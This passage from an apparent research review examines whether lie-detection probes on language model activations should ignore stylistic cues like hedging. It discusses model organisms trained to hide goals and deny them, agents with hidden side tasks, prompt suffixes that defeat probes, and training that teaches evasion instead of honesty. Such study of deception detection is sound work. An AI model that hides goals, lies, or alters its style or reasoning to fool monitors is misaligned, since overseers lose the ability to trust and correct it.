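In most of the organism tests, the lies and the honest answers still respond to questions on different topics. For example, all of the gender organism's lies are about gender, and none of its honest denials are. The probe did not learn from FIBS which topic each organism lies about, but it might still score some topics higher than others.

The Bird Labs organism suggests how large this effect could be. With free customers, it has no goal to hide, but the axial probe still ranks its denials about Bird Labs above its denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. If scores are normally distributed, that is a separation of 0.93 standard deviations. The probe's median AUROC of 0.908 corresponds to 1.88 standard deviations, and subtracting 0.93 would leave an AUROC of about 0.75.

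That is a rough and probably pessimistic estimate. The topic effect may be smaller for other goals, and some trace of the Bird Labs goal may persist with free customers. For Bird Labs, topic can't explain most of the result, because the AUROC on the same topic is 0.997 with enterprise customers.

When two organisms deny the same goal, one lying and one honestly, fine-tuning has given them different weights, so a detector might be picking up which model is answering rather than whether it is lying. Comparing one organism's lies with its own honest denials avoids this problem. But fine-tuning also taught each organism to deny its own goal, so training may have reinforced those denials more than the honest ones. The Bird Labs organism was trained on denials to both kinds of customer, which makes this an unlikely explanation for its result. The other seven organisms have no such control.

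The label filter also favours clear cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if a monitor that saw the model's reasoning was confident that the model was lying, and kept an honest denial only if the monitor was not confident of that. The probe didn't have access to the reasoning in the main test, but the test included only lies in which the model had written out what it knew. The results may not apply to a model that hides a goal without reasoning about it.

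They also removed 153 of the 700 questions because these were too general or applied to more than one goal. One example is "Do you have any undisclosed triggers?" Every organism would be lying if it said no, so such questions cannot provide honest examples. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding would probably have to start with questions like these.

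## Arguments for and against ignoring the markers

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes caught some denials whose wording showed no sign of lying, so a probe can detect lies without relying on style. That doesn't settle whether a probe should ignore style when it could help. Kumar wants probes that still work when the style changes, while Berger wants the training data to include true statements that mislead, often through their wording. Neither argues for a general rule. This section reconstructs the case for each side from points that different researchers have made.

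### The case for ignoring them

The argument has four premises:

1. The prompts that produce the training data create a link between style and lying.
2. The link weakens or reverses in other settings.
3. A speaker can change style and still lie.
4. A text classifier can already read style, so a probe is valuable for what it adds.

Kumar states the premise about prompts, calling this link "an inherent limitation of all contrastive deception datasets". *Rift* acknowledges a similar problem with the fiction-game template in its lying prompts, but adds that the template is how the experiment defines deception in practice, so a signal that carries over to new subjects is not trivial. This is a fair claim about the template, but a detector of fiction games is of little use for catching a model that lies without one.

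Removing style may not be enough to fix this. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that never mentioned the secret bit, so none of them was a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. The prompt had affected the activations independently of the reply's wording, and a probe that ignored style could still detect that effect.

The premise also doesn't cover lies that nobody requested. If a model lies to reach a goal, any hedging comes from the model itself, not from a prompt describing how a liar sounds. To extend the argument to such lies, researchers would have to show that something else links style to the label, such as the topic or which model wrote the text.

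Good evidence shows that the cues a probe learns can reverse. Kumar took probes trained on instructed lies and tested them on answers to the pressure prompts of Ren and colleagues. On three of the four Gemma models, the AUROC was between 0.147 and 0.217, so the probes usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On the 12B model, it was 0.753. But Kumar did not test whether style caused the reversals, and the two datasets also differ in topic and in what made the model lie. The measurements of style itself are less dramatic. For example, deceptive speakers hedged more in both Italian and Chinese, though expressed confidence changed a lot with the instructions.

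If the link between style and lying is unstable, the remedy may be varied training data rather than erasure, which is what Kumar recommends. The two can have the same effect, since balanced training data gives style no weight in a difference-of-means probe. When the link holds more often than it reverses, varied training data leaves style some weight, which can help.

Suppose hedging is more common in lies in 80 per cent of settings and more common in honest statements in the other 20 per cent. Suppose also, as in the break-even example, that hedging and the lie signal each separate the two classes by 1.5 standard deviations. A probe trained on all the settings together gives hedging 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the weight of the lie signal. Its average AUROC across settings is 0.870, compared with 0.856 for a probe that ignores hedging and 0.847 for one that gives hedging the same weight as the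 lie signal. This comparison assumes that the training settings are a fair sample of those where the probe will operate, but nobody has such a sample for strategic lies.

The evidence for varied training is better when researchers vary the style than when they vary the type of lie. Kumar's added styles helped, but the instruction to lie stayed the same. *Beyond Liars' Bench* instead trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, both separately and together. No type was best on every dataset, and combining them did not reliably help. The paper suggests that the mixture may blur the signal.

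The third premise is hard to dispute. Asad and colleagues made Qwen's false answers sound much more committed by adding one request to the prompt. A deceptive model could presumably do this without being asked.

But internal cues might disappear just as easily. Smith and colleagues compare lie detection to interrogation, which works to the extent that people are more stressed when they lie. Just as a person can lie without stress, a model might lie without the internal feature that usually accompanies its lies. Kumar also cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which adding suffixes to the prompt reduced the probes' recall to nearly zero.

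The premise therefore supports ignoring style only if other cues are harder to change. Berger suggests that some may be, because models may have no control over what they represent as true or false, and may need these representations to deceive. Berger adds that nobody has established whether they do need them. Until someone does, one can say only that wording is especially easy to change, because a single sentence in a prompt can do it.

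The last premise is that a probe adds little if it only reproduces counts that a text classifier can already use. In RogueAI, a classifier could often pick out the guilty agent from a few such counts, including hedges and question marks. Candussio and colleagues call this signal "stylistic rather than propositional" because it concerns how the agent speaks, not what it claims.

However, this is an argument for keeping both scores. The probe can ignore style while the overseer continues to use it. Separate scores also let the overseer give style less weight in a new setting without retraining the probe.

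The premise is also too strong if it means that a probe must find something a reader would miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors, which are language models that read an agent's actions but not its private reasoning. Some of the agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on 700 runs from one collection of tasks, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. On 3,140 runs from another collection, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The margins are small, but the text monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run, so a probe that only matched them would still be useful. A probe that detects hedges doesn't have this advantage, because counting hedges costs almost nothing.

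### The case against ignoring them

The argument against ignoring the markers is that a probe would lose real evidence of lying. Lying may cause some markers, as when a model phrases a claim tentatively because it doesn't believe it. Others may be the means of deceiving, like the chatbot's vagueness about the heater fires. Someone who monitors a model also needs accurate predictions, whether or not the probe's score corresponds to a pure concept of lying.

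Smith and colleagues support part of this. They allow that a detector could use a by-product of deception if the by-product appears consistently. Their example is that current models rarely manage complex deception without writing out the plan in their reasoning. A monitor can use this, and it would be odd to make it ignore the plan merely because the plan is text. Smith and colleagues also warn that future models may stop writing down such plans, which would leave the monitor without this cue.

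The reply is that researchers first have to show that lying causes the marker, by checking that it persists when they change how they make models lie. RogueAI used only prompts that assign roles. Asad and colleagues came closer by measuring expressed confidence under several instructions and after fine-tuning, but that marker changed with the method.

Jayabahu adds that such comparisons require the models to lie equally reliably under each method. If a model lies nearly every time it is ordered to but only half the time it is offered an incentive, the answers given under the incentive will contain fewer lies. Any marker of lying will then look weaker in those answers, even if it is just as strong in each lie.

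The point about vagueness applies to evasion but not to flat falsehoods. "Mars has one moon" is deceptive because of what it claims, and no change of tone would make it true. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading truths from their target. A probe with that target can therefore ignore deliberate vagueness without missing anything it is meant to detect.

Researchers disagree about whether detecting known falsehoods is enough. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector of known falsehoods could also catch strategic deception, though it would miss more cases. One could question the model after each test and check its answers for falsehoods. For example, if someone asks the shop's chatbot directly whether the heater has ever caught fire, it must admit the fires, lie or evade again. Berger argues that this would not catch every case, because a model can keep deceiving without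 saying anything false.

Berger proposes training probes to read what a model represents as true and what it represents its listener as believing, which could let them detect evasion while ignoring wording. An answer would count as deceptive if the model represents it as giving the listener a false belief. A misleading hedge and a candid one could then get different scores even if they used the same words. Nobody has yet built such a detector and tested it against evasive answers, and it would work only if models represent the effect of their own statements in a form that probes can read.

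The demand for good predictions also has a weakness, because a prediction can fail when the setting changes. Cooney and colleagues' main probe did worse on lies that came from training than on lies that came from a prompt. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), an ordinary probe ranked answers the wrong way round in the insider-trading scenario. So accuracy on the training distribution is a poor guide to accuracy in use. But neither result shows that style was the cue that failed, and the same worry applies to any cue whose connection with lying is unstable. This is a reason to test style in new settings before relying on it, not to exclude it.

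### How the answer depends on the use

A monitor's value depends on how many lies it catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms, so a marker that helps in the setting where the monitor will run is worth keeping. But a marker as weak as hedging helps less when lies are rare. In RogueAI, where half the answers came from the guilty agent, a hedge raised the probability of guilt from 50 to 64 per cent. If only one answer in 1,000 came from a guilty agent, the same hedge would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.18 per cent. Almost all the hedged answers would come from innocent agents, and many would express real doubt.

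A monitor may also be used to flag deceptive instructions, as Kumar suggests for his probes. The style those instructions produce is then legitimate evidence, although it is misleading when the monitor is used to check whether an answer is false.

A researcher who claims that a model represents deception internally has to meet a different standard. High accuracy does not establish this claim if style could explain the accuracy, so the researcher has to rule style out even if this removes real signal. *Position* argues that probes may pick up statistical regularities in activations rather than the features a model uses in its computations. A probe that ignores hedging and length avoids one version of this problem, but it could still be detecting the instruction, as in Jayabahu's control, or some feature that accompanies deception but plays no part in it.

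Steering is a more direct test, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations as it writes and see whether the model becomes more or less honest. A direction can detect lies well without controlling them, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports from its experiments. If the vector also contains style, steering may make the model sound more honest without making it more honest.

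There seems to be no published measurement of how honesty steering affects length or hedging, but *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) includes some suggestive examples. In one, Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about a missing cookie that the speaker has eaten. Without steering, the answer is 39 words long, attributes the disappearance to a cookie fairy and includes hedges such as "I think" and "pretty sure". With honesty vectors, the answer is a 34-word confession with none of those hedges and three assurances of honesty. In another example, the output with dishonesty vectors is a story about ninja cookies, interspersed with whispering, coughing and giggling.

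These are single samples, and the claims changed along with the style, so the confession may have fewer hedges only because it needs fewer than a story about a fairy. Still, the giggling looks more like a performance of lying than an attempt to fool anyone, and the vectors may have captured some of that performance.

Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, measured changes of style more systematically. They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters towards and away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. Two of the behaviours concerned whether a model describes its own abilities and limits accurately, but none was honesty in general. A language model then scored the answers on 15 features of style and argument. The steered text differed from unsteered text by a statistically significant amount in 424 of 495 comparisons.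 Ambiguity rose significantly in 94 per cent of the comparisons for that feature. Support for claims fell in 49 per cent and rose in 33 per cent.

Ambiguity rose for almost every behaviour, so steering itself probably causes some of the increase. If honesty steering increased hedging, a researcher would need to compare it with equally strong steering in an unrelated direction before concluding that honest models hedge more.

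The same study suggests that removing a style direction from a steering vector might not help much. At the layers where Adarsh and colleagues intervened, the behaviour vectors were almost perpendicular to the vectors for features such as formality, so there was little to remove. Steering changed those features anyway, presumably through later layers. Adding a second vector to push the feature back worked better. It restored the original score in 78 per cent of cases, and the model kept the steered preference in about 93 per cent. The text therefore still needs to be checked for style changes, even when the steering vector is perpendicular to style.

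Tests of side effects can miss changes in wording. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) checks whether honesty steering also alters arbitrary preferences, such as a choice between blue and red. This is a sensible control, but it can't detect a change in length or hedging because the model is allowed to answer only "My choice: Yes" or "My choice: No".

A model rewarded during training for a low lie score may learn to change its style instead of becoming honest. This risk is consistent with *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which found that such training can lead to either honesty or evasion.

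### Middle positions

One compromise is to ignore only the stylistic markers that the prompts created. A researcher would give the honest and dishonest prompts the same instructions about style, and let the probe use any marker that still distinguishes the responses. Kumar's added styles are a step in this direction, though the general policy is this report's reconstruction. The policy requires experiments with several kinds of prompt, because a single dataset can't show which markers would persist across them.

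Another option is to make the lie probe ignore evasiveness and score evasiveness separately. Natarajan and colleagues trained separate probes for evasion and other types of deception, and Kumar favours several probes over a single direction, but neither proposes this exact division. Using two scores would raise more false alarms. If each score flags 1 per cent of honest answers, together they could flag as many as 2 per cent. Keeping the total at 1 per cent requires stricter thresholds, which catch fewer lies.

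*The Geometry of Lies* tests a detector that combines two signals, one direction for the model's knowledge and another for the persona it adopts. On lies and honest answers with identical text, the combination scored 0.066 higher than a simpler detector that the paper calls the extended contrast, but no better than an ordinary probe at the same layer. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, the combination caught 38 per cent of lies, while the extended contrast alone caught 47 per cent. Adding a second signal can therefore improve the ranking but make the detector worse at the strict thresholds a monitor would need.

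A third option is to report accuracy both with and without style and let readers decide which matters. In the break-even example, the probe that adds hedging to the lie signal has an AUROC of 0.933. This falls to 0.856 when lies are compared only with honest answers that contain the same amount of hedging. A classifier that sees only the hedging also scores 0.856. From all three numbers, readers could see that the probe detects something besides hedging, and that its score of 0.933 depends on hedging staying informative. Many papers report a text-only baseline, but few also test the probe on answers matched for style.

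These policies have different consequences for different lies. In one RogueAI scenario, one agent is a superhero called Sentinel and the other is a villain called Omnicron who pretends to be Sentinel. Players identified the impostor in 46.7 per cent of games, compared with 59.9 per cent in the scenario about the festival's email, though Candussio and colleagues could not rule out chance (p = 0.14).

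Omnicron's heroic voice is part of the deception, but it is useless as evidence because the real Sentinel has the same voice. A probe can therefore ignore a marker that is part of the deception without losing evidence. A separate score for evasiveness should also ignore the voice and respond only to dodged questions. When reporting accuracy, the researcher should compare Omnicron's answers with the real Sentinel's. A comparison with an ordinary assistant's answers would count detecting the heroic voice as detecting deception.

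Evasive non-answers are a harder case. Candussio and colleagues print an exchange that appears to come from the scenario about stolen university passwords. When the detective asks what the agent was doing at the time, the agent praises the question, describes its usual evening routine, says it was busy with everyday requests and offers to explain how it normally operates. Candussio and colleagues don't say whether this agent is guilty.

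Either agent could have a reason to be vague. The guilty one is hiding the theft, while the innocent one suffered a shutdown that it finds embarrassing and is supposed to mention only if pressed. A lie probe that ignores vagueness may miss the guilty agent whenever it avoids a direct falsehood, but a probe that treats vagueness as lying may flag the innocent one. Scoring vagueness separately works better, if people read a high score as a sign that the agent is withholding something and not as proof of guilt.

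The overseer could then ask a follow-up question, but it has to suit the kind of deception. Cooney and colleagues asked models whether they had lied, whether they had been honest and whether their answer was truthful. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the first wording and 0.79 for the other two, and the ranking varied across models. All three questions are suited to detecting false statements. An agent that has said nothing false can truthfully deny having lied, so the overseer would do better to ask whether anything unusual happened to the agent around the time of the theft, or whether its answer left anything out.

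The case for letting a probe use style is weakest for confident falsehoods. "Mars has one moon, Phobos, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877" contains no hedging or evasion, so an evasiveness score would miss it. A probe that had learned to associate lying with hesitation would treat the sentence's fluency as a sign of honesty, and making the probe ignore style would remove that error. If the training lies had sounded confident, as some of Gemma's did, a probe that relied on style would catch the falsehood, but it would also flag the equally confident true statement that Mars has two moons.
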